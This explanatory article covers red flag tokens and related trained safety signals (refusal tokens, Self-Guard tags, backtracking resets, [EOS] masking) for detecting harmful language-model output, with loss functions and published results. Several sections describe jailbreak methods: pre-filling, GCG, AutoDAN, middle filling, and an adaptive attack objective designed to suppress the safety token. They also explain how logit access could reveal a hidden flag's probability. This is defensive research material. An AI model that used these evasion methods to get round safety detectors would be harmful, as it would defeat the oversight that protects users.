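# Red flag tokens and separate safety classifiers for detecting harmful language model content

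## How a verdict on harm can be read from a language model

A red flag token is a reserved item in a language model's vocabulary that developers train the model to emit when a conversation contains harmful content or is about to. The model that answers the user therefore also detects its own harmful output. Chatbot operators more often use a separate component for detection, either a second language model that reads the conversation and returns a verdict, or a small classifier that turns a model's internal state into a score. *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues) proposed the token in February 2025. Revisions in July and October each changed the paper's experiments and claims, so any finding cited from it needs a version.

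### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 items. From the text so far the model computes a long list of numbers, the final hidden state *h*. Every vocabulary item *j* has a vector $u_j$ of the same length, and the dot product of the two vectors gives that item's logit, its raw score $z_j$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, which in this notation is

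$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}, \qquad z_j = u_j \cdot h.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "The kettle is" the logits were 5 for "boiling", 2 for "empty" and 1 for "purple". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

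A language model's vocabulary includes special tokens that never occur in ordinary writing. They mark things like the start of a user's turn or the end of a reply, and software removes them before anyone reads the text. Developers usually leave a few of them unused. In the February version, Xhonneux and colleagues used one of these spare tokens as the red flag in each of the three open models they trained (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5), so they didn't have to enlarge the vocabulary. The model assigns the flag a probability at every position, whatever token it then emits. An operator can therefore read a flag probability of, say, 2% even where the model writes an ordinary word like "then".

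### How training changes the prediction

After training a model on very large amounts of text, developers fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Given a request for a bomb recipe, the model learns to put most of its probability on an opening such as "I can't help with that". Xhonneux and colleagues object that this forces a large change in the model's output and may leave it open to any attack that makes an agreeable opening likely. In pre-filling, the clearest example, the user supplies the first words of the reply, perhaps "Sure, here is", and the model continues from a point where it should already have refused.

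The usual measure of error, or loss, for next-token prediction is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The same measure works for a two-way safe/unsafe decision. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a company report on a safety classifier, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) started the weights of their classifier layer at zero, so it initially gave "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability for every input, with a loss of exactly ln 2, or about 0.69. When they used the usual random starting weights, the classifier learned to give the same answer for every input.

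KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. For a new distribution *p* and an old one *q*, it is the sum over all tokens of *p* log(*p*/*q*). It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 0.37 if the old model split its probability evenly between two words and the new model splits it 90 to 10. Developers add it to the training objective when they want a model to learn one new behaviour and otherwise stay the same, and the red flag method combines it with cross-entropy for that purpose.

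Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module keeps an original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, while two narrow matrices of width 8 have 64,000 together. Because the module is separate, an operator can attach it, remove it or move it to another copy of the same model. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flagging behaviour in a LoRA module.

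### Three ways to get a verdict

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They sort guardrails partly by whether they act before the prompt reaches the model, during generation, or after the reply is complete. In their definition, a guardrail may inspect the prompt, the response or the model's internal features, and it returns either "allow" or "block".

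With a red flag token, the model that writes the answer also produces the verdict. Its hidden state at any position depends only on the prompt and the reply up to that point. Immediately after the prompt, the flag probability can reflect only the prompt, and each later position adds one token of the reply. Pre-filled words are treated as part of the reply, and in the February tests the detector could check the flag probability over them. If the model emits the red flag token, it stays in the sequence as input for everything that follows.

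A guard model writes its verdict as text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the guard receives a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, then outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" with a category attached. The guard can judge a prompt before the answering model starts, or a reply after that model has finished. An operator can also run it on a partial reply, but Lenin and colleagues point out that writing a label after every token multiplies the computation by the length of the label. A guard can also produce a graded score. The image guard described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) computes one from the likelihoods of only two possible answers, "Yes" and "No".

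A classifier head computes a verdict from the model's hidden state without generating text. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), to give a number between zero and one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this design to test whether a sentence is grammatical, reading the hidden state at the sentence's last token and fitting *w* and *b* by cross-entropy. A harm probe works the same way but is trained on labels for harm. The head can also be attached to a different model from the one answering. Lenin and colleagues put theirs on a separate small model that follows the reply token by token, and the Qwen Team's streaming guard has one head that classifies the prompt and another that classifies each token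 of the response.

| Detector | Text it can draw on | When a verdict is available | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag token | Prompt and reply so far | At every token, from the end of the prompt onwards | The answering model's token probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune it |
| Verdict word from a guard model | Prompt alone, or prompt and full reply | Before the reply begins, or after it ends | The text |
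| Head on the answering model | Prompt and reply so far | At every token | The answering model's hidden states |
| Head on a separate model | Prompt and reply so far | At every token | The text, passed on as it appears |

A detector that has access to the reply may not use it. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues built, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from their first token, so a classifier could reach a low loss by judging the prompt alone. The resulting guard correctly handled only 13.9% of matched pairs, each made up of one prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply. Red flag tokens, like heads, can pick up this shortcut if training rewards them straight after the prompt.

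### Two meanings of "generative"

Xhonneux and colleagues call their approach "fundamentally generative rather than discriminative", but that description is wrong under the older statistical meanings of these words.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of classifier. A generative classifier models inputs and labels jointly. It learns how common each class is and what inputs from each class look like, then applies Bayes' rule to find the more likely class. Suppose a tenth of all prompts are harmful, and the word "detonator" appears in 20% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. A prompt with that word is harmful with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.009), or about 69%. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, estimates the probability of the class given the input directly. It fits a weight for "detonator" from labelled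 prompts without estimating how often the word occurs in either class. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) still defines discriminative text classifiers this way and gives a neural network with a classification head as an example.

For language models, the position of the label is a handy test. Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, note that generative text classifiers traditionally place the label before the text, so that the model learns the probability of the text given the label. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) applies the idea to moderation. Its guard compares how well the text fits each label:

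$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}),$$

and with equal prior odds it calls the text unsafe when *s* is positive. Predicting a verdict word from a fully visible conversation appears there as a special case, the one that ordinary guard models follow.

The red flag token comes after the text it classifies. The model learns the probability of the flag given the preceding words, which makes it discriminative in Ng and Jordan's sense. Xhonneux and colleagues use "generative" to mean that the label is part of the generated sequence and is fed back into the model as input. This looser usage is common among guard developers. Lenin and colleagues call their earlier guard a generative classifier because it reads a prompt and then writes a label, and the Qwen Team calls the version of its guard that writes verdicts "Generative Qwen3Guard".

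Ng and Jordan showed that logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, reaches a lower error than naive Bayes, a simple generative one, when training data are plentiful, but that naive Bayes can approach its own higher error limit with far fewer examples. Under certain conditions, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of input features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Xue and Titterington questioned how reliable this pattern is in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*. Even if the pattern holds, it gives no reason to expect a red flag token to learn from fewer examples than a classifier head, because both are discriminative.

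The remaining novelty is that the flag enters the text and can affect what the model writes next, but this plays only a small role in the February version. The training objective pushes the model to continue after a flag much as the original model would have continued without one. For detection, Xhonneux and colleagues compare the flag's probability with a threshold instead of waiting for the token to appear, so the text doesn't need to contain a flag.

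### From the token to a linear head

The flag probability and the output of a linear head look like different kinds of object, but a short calculation shows how close they are. It is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at even odds and negative below them. The sigmoid function is the inverse of the log-odds, so the log-odds of a linear head are just

$$w \cdot h + b.$$

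For the red flag token, written rf, the softmax gives

$$p_{\text{rf}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{rf}})}{\exp(z_{\text{rf}}) + \sum_{j \neq \text{rf}} \exp(z_j)}, \qquad 1 - p_{\text{rf}} = \frac{\sum_{j \neq \text{rf}} \exp(z_j)}{\exp(z_{\text{rf}}) + \sum_{j \neq \text{rf}} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{rf}}}{1 - p_{\text{rf}}} = z_{\text{rf}} - \log \sum_{j \neq \text{rf}} \exp(z_j) = u_{\text{rf}} \cdot h - \log \sum_{j \neq \text{rf}} \exp(u_j \cdot h).$$

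The term $u_{\text{rf}} \cdot h$ is a linear head on the final hidden state, with the flag token's own vector as its weights. The subtracted term, which an ordinary head lacks, combines the logits of every other token in the vocabulary, so the flag competes with ordinary words for probability. This term is usually close to the largest of those logits and changes from position to position.

The flag can have the same logit at two positions, say 4, but different probabilities. If the model is in the middle of a set phrase, one word might have a logit of 13 while the rest hardly count. The subtracted term is then about 13, so the log-odds are −9 and the flag probability is about 0.0001. If many continuations are plausible and the subtracted term is 10, the log-odds are −6 and the probability is about 0.0025. A head with weights $u_{\text{rf}}$ would return the same score at both positions, but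 a threshold of 0.001, the value that Xhonneux and colleagues set for Llama in February, would flag only the second. Training can offset this by raising the flag's logit wherever the next word is nearly certain, but the model has to learn this extra adjustment, which a head doesn't need.

The same expression can be rearranged as

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{rf}}}{1 - p_{\text{rf}}} = -\log \sum_{j \neq \text{rf}} \exp\big(-(u_{\text{rf}} - u_j) \cdot h\big).$$

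Each quantity $(u_{\text{rf}} - u_j) \cdot h$ is the log-ratio of the flag's probability to that of one ordinary token. *All or None* (2024) uses the linearity of such log-ratios in the final hidden state to connect next-token prediction with linear probing. The flag therefore behaves like a very large set of linear heads, one for each ordinary token, in which the lowest score largely decides the outcome. In the simpler case of a guard that compares only "Yes" with "No", the score is exactly one linear head on the guard's own hidden state if the two adjustable constants in the *ShieldGemma 2* formula are left out.

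Xhonneux and colleagues describe adding a constant to the flag's logit to tune the detector's strictness. This shifts the flag's log-odds by that constant, just as changing *b* does for a head. A head is more flexible in other ways. It can read intermediate layers, whereas the token depends on the final one, and it can work on a model whose weights haven't been changed. Training a head can also reshape the model's internal states, as when Lenin and colleagues trained their head and the underlying model together. So if a fine-tuned red flag token outperforms a probe on an unmodified model, the improvement may come from the fine-tuning rather than the token.

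### Error rates and attacker access

Two rates describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A detector that flags 180 of 200 harmful replies and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has rates of 90% and 2%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. When harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Among 100,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful, the same detector would raise 90 correct flags and 1,998 false ones.

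Xhonneux and colleagues mostly report a defence success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in a refusal or a flag. This rate measures the model and its detector together. It fits the definition in Wang and colleagues' survey, where a jailbreak succeeds only if the attacker gets past both the model's safety training and the guardrail. But a model that refuses nearly everything will score well even if its detector is useless, so the rate can't replace the detector's own true positive rate.

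All these numbers also depend on what the attacker can do. In the February version, black-box access means that the user gets text from the model through a website or a programming interface but can't see weights or logits. The provider inspects the probabilities and removes special tokens before returning any output. Grey-box access adds features such as pre-filling or a view of the logits of ordinary tokens. The provider can show these logits but not the softmax probabilities of all ordinary tokens, because an attacker could subtract their sum from one to get the combined probability of the hidden tokens, including the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues treat access to a fine-tuning service as a separate and more permissive setting, in which the attacker can change the model's behaviour without having its weights.

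White-box access means having a model's weights and internal states. Xhonneux and colleagues do not claim that the token protects a model in this setting, since someone who runs the model privately can use a harmful answer even if it is flagged. They still ran some white-box attacks to test the method's limits. Wang and colleagues instead use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe whether a guardrail needs access to the internals of the model it protects. A red flag token needs the model's token probabilities, and a probe on the answering model needs its hidden states. A separate guard model can work without access to the protected model's internals.

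## Choosing what the token means and where it may appear

A developer who adds a safety token to a language model has to decide what the token stands for and where the model may emit it. The token can stand for a behaviour, usually refusal, or for a property of the content, usually harm. These two meanings often apply to different replies. If a user asks for a nerve gas recipe and the model declines, its reply contains nothing harmful, so only a refusal token would apply. A harm token would be needed to flag a short story in which the model, without refusing anything, had worked a usable recipe into the plot.

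The token's position determines what evidence it can reflect. At the start of the reply, the model has seen only the request, so a token there could catch the direct question about nerve gas but would probably miss the story. A later token can reflect the reply itself, but by then the model has already written part of it. Most developers have also made the token trigger an action, such as deleting the text before it.

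### Before the response

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used a token to mark the model's behaviour, putting [refuse] in front of every refusal in the training data and [respond] in front of every ordinary answer. The fine-tuned model generates one of the two before anything else, and the rest of the reply tends to match. Their example is a question that assumes George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", a novel by H.G. Wells. The output can begin "[refuse] George Orwell did not write" or "[respond] George Orwell wrote".

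That question is harmless, and most of the refusals in this work have little to do with harm. The main dataset, CoCoNot, has five categories: unsafe requests, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, requests the model isn't equipped to fulfil, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person with opinions or feelings.

The model emits [refuse] whenever the token's probability exceeds a threshold the operator sets. If the probability is 0.3, the model refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and answers at a threshold of 0.5. Without such a token, a developer who wants a different refusal rate has to retrain the model on a different mix of data.

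Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general chat data, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples (acceptable requests that resemble ones the model should refuse). They tested it on 1,000 questions that called for a refusal and 379 that didn't, and used a larger model to judge the replies. Adding the token raised the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were correct and the share of necessary refusals it made, from 0.918 to 0.940. Wrongful refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3% of the contrast questions. Training on the contrast examples reduced this error more than adding the token did. Without those examples, the model wrongly refused about a third of the contrast questions, with or without the token.

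The refusal rate on unsafe requests was already 99.2% without the token and rose to 99.5% with it. So although the experiment shows that a token can help a model sort requests, it provides little evidence about detecting harm.

Lowering the threshold for the single token to 0.1 raised refusals of unsafe requests to 100%, but it also raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%. A separate token for each category gave finer control. Jain and colleagues applied the 0.1 threshold to only two categories. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for humanizing requests and from 85.6% to 93.6% for questions without a determinate answer, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Suppressing one category's token usually had little effect on the others. Humanizing requests were the exception because many of them also fit another category. A request for stock tips, for instance, might call for a refusal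 on safety grounds or because the model has no current prices.

A token in this position predicts a reply that hasn't been written yet, so it can be wrong. After [refuse], the judge classified 1,019 replies as refusals and 29 as answers. After [respond], it classified 277 as answers and 46 as refusals, so about 14% of the replies that began with [respond] were refusals. Many of the mismatches after [refuse] came from humanizing requests, where the model disclaimed any personal opinion and then summarised the evidence. The token made the model more consistent. Over five attempts at each question, the model gave the same type of reply every time for 87% of questions, compared with 81% without the token.

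A token at the start of the reply lets the operator stop the model before it writes a harmful word, but detection then depends on a single decision. Jain and colleagues assume that users aren't malicious, but note that someone could insert [respond] at the end of the prompt or the start of the reply if the provider failed to block it. Pre-filling also bypasses the decision, since the reply has already begun.

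### After the response

*Self-Guard* (2023) trains a model to review each finished response and add the tag [harmful] or [harmless] at the end before the user receives it. The tag describes the response's content. A reply that explains how to disable a burglar alarm for a break-in should end in [harmful], while a refusal of the same request, such as "I can't help with that", should end in [harmless].

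An unsigned Chinese-language summary of *SELF-GUARD* describes two stages of training. The first teaches the model to recognise harmful text in general. The developers rank sentences from existing moderation datasets by toxicity score, take the highest-scoring ones as harmful examples and draw harmless examples at random from those that score zero. The second stage teaches the model to check each of its own responses for harm and attach the matching tag. This split makes sense, since a model could learn to add a tag reliably without learning to choose the right one.

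*Self-Guard* aims to combine safety training with an external filter while avoiding the overhead of running a second model. Because the tag comes last, it can reflect the complete reply, including a harmful final paragraph or a set of steps that look harmless individually but are dangerous together.

The delay is a serious drawback for a chatbot. Most chat services show a reply as the model writes it, but here the operator has to hold back the whole reply until the tag arrives. A reply that hits a length limit may have no tag at all, so the operator also needs a rule for missing tags. The jailbreak prompt is still in the model's context when it generates the tag, so an attacker who can get the model to write something harmful may also be able to get it to write "harmless".

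### During the response, with the text discarded

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can abandon a partly written reply and start again. The paper gives the example "Here is a vile letter [RESET] Sorry I cannot help with that." Once the reply is complete, software deletes everything up to and including [RESET] and returns the rest. The token both marks the text before it as unsafe and triggers the new attempt. The discarded words stay in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which can help it avoid the same mistake.

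The training data pair each prompt with a safe and an unsafe response. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe response off at random points until Llama Guard 2, a separate guard model, classified the fragment as unsafe. They then trained the model to continue from that fragment with [RESET] and the safe response. The loss excludes the fragment, so the model doesn't learn to produce it.

After this supervised stage, Llama-3-8B used [RESET] in only 0.2% of its replies to the safety test prompts. A second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In some pairs, the preferred response started unsafely, reset and ended safely, while the alternative stayed unsafe. In others, the preferred response was safe throughout, while the alternative reset for no reason and turned unsafe. After this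 second stage, Llama reset in 49.9% of replies.

Zhang and colleagues report in the abstracts of both the preprint and the 2025 conference version that unsafe outputs from Llama-3-8B fell from 6.1% to 1.5% on 1,033 harmful prompts. But the preprint's results table lists a starting rate of 5.2% for the model that received both training stages without backtracking. The only overall rate of 6.1% in that table is for Gemma-2-2B after backtracking training, so the baseline in the abstracts is probably a mistake. The table still shows a large improvement for Llama, by a factor of about 3.5 instead of four. Gemma improved less, from 10.8% to 6.1%.

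Zhang and colleagues checked helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on skills such as writing and mathematics. Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The safety figures depend heavily on Llama Guard 2, which filtered the training pairs, selected the unsafe fragments and labelled the test replies. Any kind of harm it fails to detect would be missing from both the training data and the error count.

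Llama reset far more often than its unsafe rate without backtracking suggests it needed to, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discard safe text. On the safety prompts, users waited an extra second on average for the first word that was not later discarded, and useful output per second fell by about 12%. Subtracting 5 from the logit of [RESET] removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety, but subtracting 20 doubled the unsafe rate. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

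### Attacks on backtracking

Zhang and colleagues then attacked their own models in four ways. They assumed the attacker can plan with a copy of the weights but must attack through a service that removes [RESET] from prompts and discards withdrawn text. Besides pre-filling, they used two established methods, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string, usually gibberish, that makes a chosen harmful opening more likely when added to the request. AutoDAN has the same goal but uses a language model to rewrite handcrafted jailbreak prompts, so its attacks read like ordinary text.

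The fourth attack was adaptive. It extends GCG to look for a string *a* that makes the model write a harmful target text *t* in reply to a prompt *x* without resetting, by minimising

$$-\log p(t \mid x, a) + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 5 + \log p(\text{RESET} \mid x, a, t_{<i})\big).$$

The first term rewards the harmful text. The second penalizes each position where the probability of [RESET] is above $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If the model writes the target but resets later, the attack continues with all the text before the reset as its new target. The attack ran for up to an hour per prompt on one H100 processor, roughly four times the computation usually allowed for GCG.

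| Attack | Llama, standard training | Llama, backtracking | Gemma, standard training | Gemma, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Backtracking works best against pre-filling, where the attacker supplies a harmful opening to the reply. Llama reset in 98.9% of these replies. The model was trained to retract this kind of opening, and a token that could appear only at the start would come too early to react to it.

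The adaptive attack probably understates what a determined attacker could do. It did suppress the token, cutting Llama's reset rate from 69% under GCG to 36.5%. But on Gemma it succeeded less often than plain GCG, despite the extra computation, and AutoDAN, an existing general-purpose attack, succeeded more often on both models without targeting the token. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are far from adequately robust.

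### Learning how far to go back

Resetting is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead trains the model to specify how many tokens to withdraw. If the model writes a 12-token insult in the middle of a useful answer, it then emits one token that names the category of violation and another that means "backtrack by 12". Software deletes those 12 tokens from the user's copy, and the answer continues. A small buffer between the model and the user is enough to do this almost in real time.

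In the preprint of February 2026, Sel and colleagues describe how they built supervised examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so that they knew both the correct distance and the correct continuation. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own replies and a second language model, the critic, scores them:

- +1 for a reply without violations, and −1 for a violation that the model leaves in place
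- −0.5 for withdrawing harmless text
- +1 for withdrawing a violation and continuing safely and usefully, and −0.2 if the continuation is unsafe, incoherent or useless

A reply that becomes harmful and then recovers gets the same reward as one that was never harmful. The reward therefore gives the model a reason to avoid harm from the start only because a correction might fail.

On a set of harmful queries from real chat logs, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 27% of the time against the ordinary instruction-tuned model, 16% after the supervised stage and 1% after reinforcement learning. The supervised stage accounted for most of the improvement against "middle filling", in which the attacker inserts malicious content after a harmless beginning, cutting success from 81% to 5%. Reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3%. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within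 0.3 percentage points of the original model's. Sel and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack from Zhang and colleagues, and its success rate matched ordinary GCG's, at 4.7% on one benchmark and 4.3% on another. This result adds little evidence, because the adaptive attack was no stronger than GCG on Gemma in the original tests.

One of their experiments tested whether the position of the backtracking tokens matters. The attack success rate on the harmful queries was 1% with full backtracking, 7% when they blocked the tokens only in the middle of a reply, and 18% when they blocked them everywhere. Most of the benefit in this test therefore remained without mid-reply corrections, but several times as many attacks succeeded as with full backtracking.

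Other developers have applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so have more places where harmful content can appear. In *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Findings of ACL 2026), Huang, Zhai and colleagues train such models to emit a Self-Reflection token and recover from harmful output. They report that HCR, a safety measure on which lower is better, fell from 13.8% to 4.1%, and that the method also improved safety under several attacks, including an adaptive one. *REFLECTOR* (2026) uses two tokens. In its example, the model begins to list the steps of a cyberattack, emits a "reflect" token and condemns the plan, then emits an "explore" token and turns to legal security work.

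Recovery may not need a trained token. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) has a model monitor and correct its output as it runs, and reports that attack success fell from 77.5% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Part of the gain from backtracking may therefore come from having the model recheck its own text, whatever form the signal takes.

### An end token at any position

Diffusion language models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in an order set by the decoding method rather than from left to right. This makes "before" and "after" much less meaningful, and an attacker can give the model a harmful template with blanks to fill. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) respond by training the model to fill such blanks with the end-of-sequence token, [EOS], which normally marks the end of a text or pads unused space.

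In an example from Jeung and colleagues, a harmful sentence about breaking into a car has three masked tokens, and the training target is "To break into a car, [EOS] [EOS] door and [EOS] the ignition." For safe responses, the target is the original words. They vary the share of masked tokens at random, so the model trains on nearly empty responses as well as nearly complete ones.

They applied the method to three diffusion models using 30,000 examples. The success rate of the DIJA template attack fell from 82.9% to 1.3% on LLaDA and from 84.4% to zero on Dream. The method was less effective against attacks that disguise the request. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request inside another task, still succeeded 16.7% of the time on LLaDA. Similarly, AutoDAN was the most successful attack against backtracking. Both methods seem to handle harmful text already in the reply more reliably than a request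 that hides its purpose.

[EOS] both signals harm and suppresses the content, and it helps that the model already knows the token. When Jeung and colleagues replaced it with a token unseen in training, the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 63.2 to 60.5. With the common word "the", the score was 55.7. However, a reused token keeps its old meaning. The probability of [EOS] can serve as a harm monitor, but it also rises when a harmless reply is about to end. Jeung and colleagues therefore check it only at the first position of the reply for early rejection, because a short answer such as "okay" could look harmful at later positions. With a threshold of 0.9, the model rejected harmful prompts six times as fast and wrongly refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A threshold of 0.8 made rejection 19.3 times as fast, with somewhat more refusals.

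Jeung and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the method avoids false refusals on long harmless prompts. On 70 such prompts, LLaDA complied 55.7% of the time before the training and 47.1% after it. For LLaDA-1.5, a second version of the model, compliance rose from 45.7% to 54.3%.

### Anywhere in the response, with the text unchanged

The red flag token of Xhonneux and colleagues stands for harm, like the *Self-Guard* tag, and can appear anywhere in the reply, like [RESET]. Unlike [RESET] or [EOS], it has no built-in effect on the reply, so the operator decides how to respond to it. A mistaken flag therefore needn't spoil a good answer, whereas a mistaken reset always discards text. But a correct flag doesn't protect anyone until software or a person acts on it.

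If the flag can appear anywhere, the model can use it to mark an openly harmful request, a story that turns into harmful instructions, or a harmful opening that an attacker has pre-filled. Harm that becomes clear only later in the response can't be flagged until then, when it may be too late to withdraw text the user has already seen. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the flag at a fixed position, as a baseline for their attack tests.

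Training labels are harder to define for a token that may appear anywhere. A refusal token and a closing tag each have only one possible place, but in a 300-token reply that turns harmful around token 40, the right place for a flag is a matter of judgement. Zhang and colleagues use a guard model to locate the harm by testing fragments of the reply. Sel and colleagues avoid the problem by inserting the harmful passage themselves. Jeung and colleagues treat every masked word in a harmful reply as harmful, which is simple but also trains the model to suppress harmless words such as "the" in those replies. The developer of a red flag token must make the same choice, and must also decide whether to flag a harmful request that is followed by a refusal.

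## Training a model to emit the red flag token

Xhonneux and colleagues mostly define what counts as harmful through their choice of data. Their harmful examples are replies that comply with harmful requests, and their harmless examples are replies to ordinary requests. They don't mark the word where a reply becomes harmful. Training raises the probability of the red flag token across a stretch of each harmful reply, while two penalties limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour. The February 2025 version uses the following procedure.

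### Preparing the data and the token

The harmful examples start from the training prompts of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each prompt, Xhonneux and colleagues sampled 32 continuations from a model with its refusals disabled, because an ordinary chat model would have declined most of the requests. Sampling many continuations per prompt teaches the model being trained that the same harm can be worded in many ways, but it adds little variety of subject.

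The harmless examples are 5,000 items from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of everyday instructions with answers. Neither Alpaca nor the source of the harmful examples is designed to supply harmful requests that the model refuses, or innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" A model could therefore fit the data quite well by flagging dangerous topics instead of harmful replies. Jain and colleagues used innocent requests that sound dangerous as contrast examples, which helped them reduce wrongful refusals.

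A developer could fill both gaps by adding such conversations to the harmless set. Training would then keep the flag's probability low when the model declines a request for a nerve gas recipe, so the flag would come closer to marking harmful replies than conversations about harmful topics. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the token and harmfulness depends on the data they provide.

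The developer chooses an unused reserved token in the model's vocabulary as the red flag token. This keeps the vocabulary at its original size and the KL divergence finite. KL divergence involves dividing the new model's probability for each token by the old model's, and the old model already gives a reserved token some tiny probability. It would give a newly added token none, making the divergence infinite unless the developer also added the token to the old model. A reserved token also has no earlier meaning to interfere with its new one, unlike the end-of-sequence token that Jeung and colleagues reused, but the model has to learn its meaning from scratch.

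### The three loss terms

Suppose a harmful reply begins "Sure, here are the steps". "Sure" is at position 0, the comma at 1, "here" at 2, "are" at 3 and "the" at 4. The developer sets a minimum offset *k*, the earliest position at which training rewards the flag, and draws a random index *i* for each example. With *k* = 2 and *i* = 4, the training sequence becomes "Sure, here are [rf] the steps".

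The first term, the flag loss, is the cross-entropy on the flag at every position from *k* to *i*:

$$L_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \log p_\theta(\text{rf} \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_{<j}$ is the part of the harmful reply before position *j*, and $p_\theta$ is the model being trained. In the example, the flag counts as the correct next token after "Sure,", "Sure, here" and "Sure, here are", even though the sequence contains it only once. Without this term, the flag would stay as rare as it was in the original model. Summing over a range of positions also stops the model from learning to emit the flag at only one position in the reply.

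The second term is a KL divergence on the rest of the harmful reply. It compares the trained model, which has the flag in its context, with a reference model that reads the same text without the flag:

$$L_{\text{after}} = \sum_{j \geq i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}, \text{rf}, y_{i:j-1}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<j})\big).$$

The reference model is the model before any flag training. The penalty prevents the flag from changing the text that follows it, since an unfamiliar token in the middle of a sentence could otherwise disrupt the reply or trigger a refusal. It also discourages repeated flags, because the reference model gives the flag almost no probability at any position. If an operator leaves an emitted flag in the context, the flag probability should therefore fall afterwards, even if the reply stays harmful.

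The third term is a KL divergence over harmless conversations, with prompt *x′* and reply *y′*:

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<j}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<j})\big).$$

A model that gave the flag a high probability everywhere would have a flag loss near zero but be useless as a detector. The harmless term gives such a model a high loss. It also penalises any other change to ordinary replies, such as a different tone or a missing fact.

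The complete objective is the weighted sum

$$L = 3\,L_{\text{flag}} + L_{\text{after}} + 8\,L_{\text{harmless}}.$$

None of the terms rewards the model for writing the harmful text. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained models to backtrack using preference training, which rewards a whole sequence of harmful text followed by a reset. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this may also make the harmful text more likely.

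### The training loop

Each update follows the same steps:

1. Take a batch of harmful and harmless conversations.
2. Draw an index *i* for each harmful reply and insert the flag there.
3. In half of the cases, hide the earlier context from the model.
4. Run the model in training on both kinds of conversation, and run the reference model on the same conversations without the flag.
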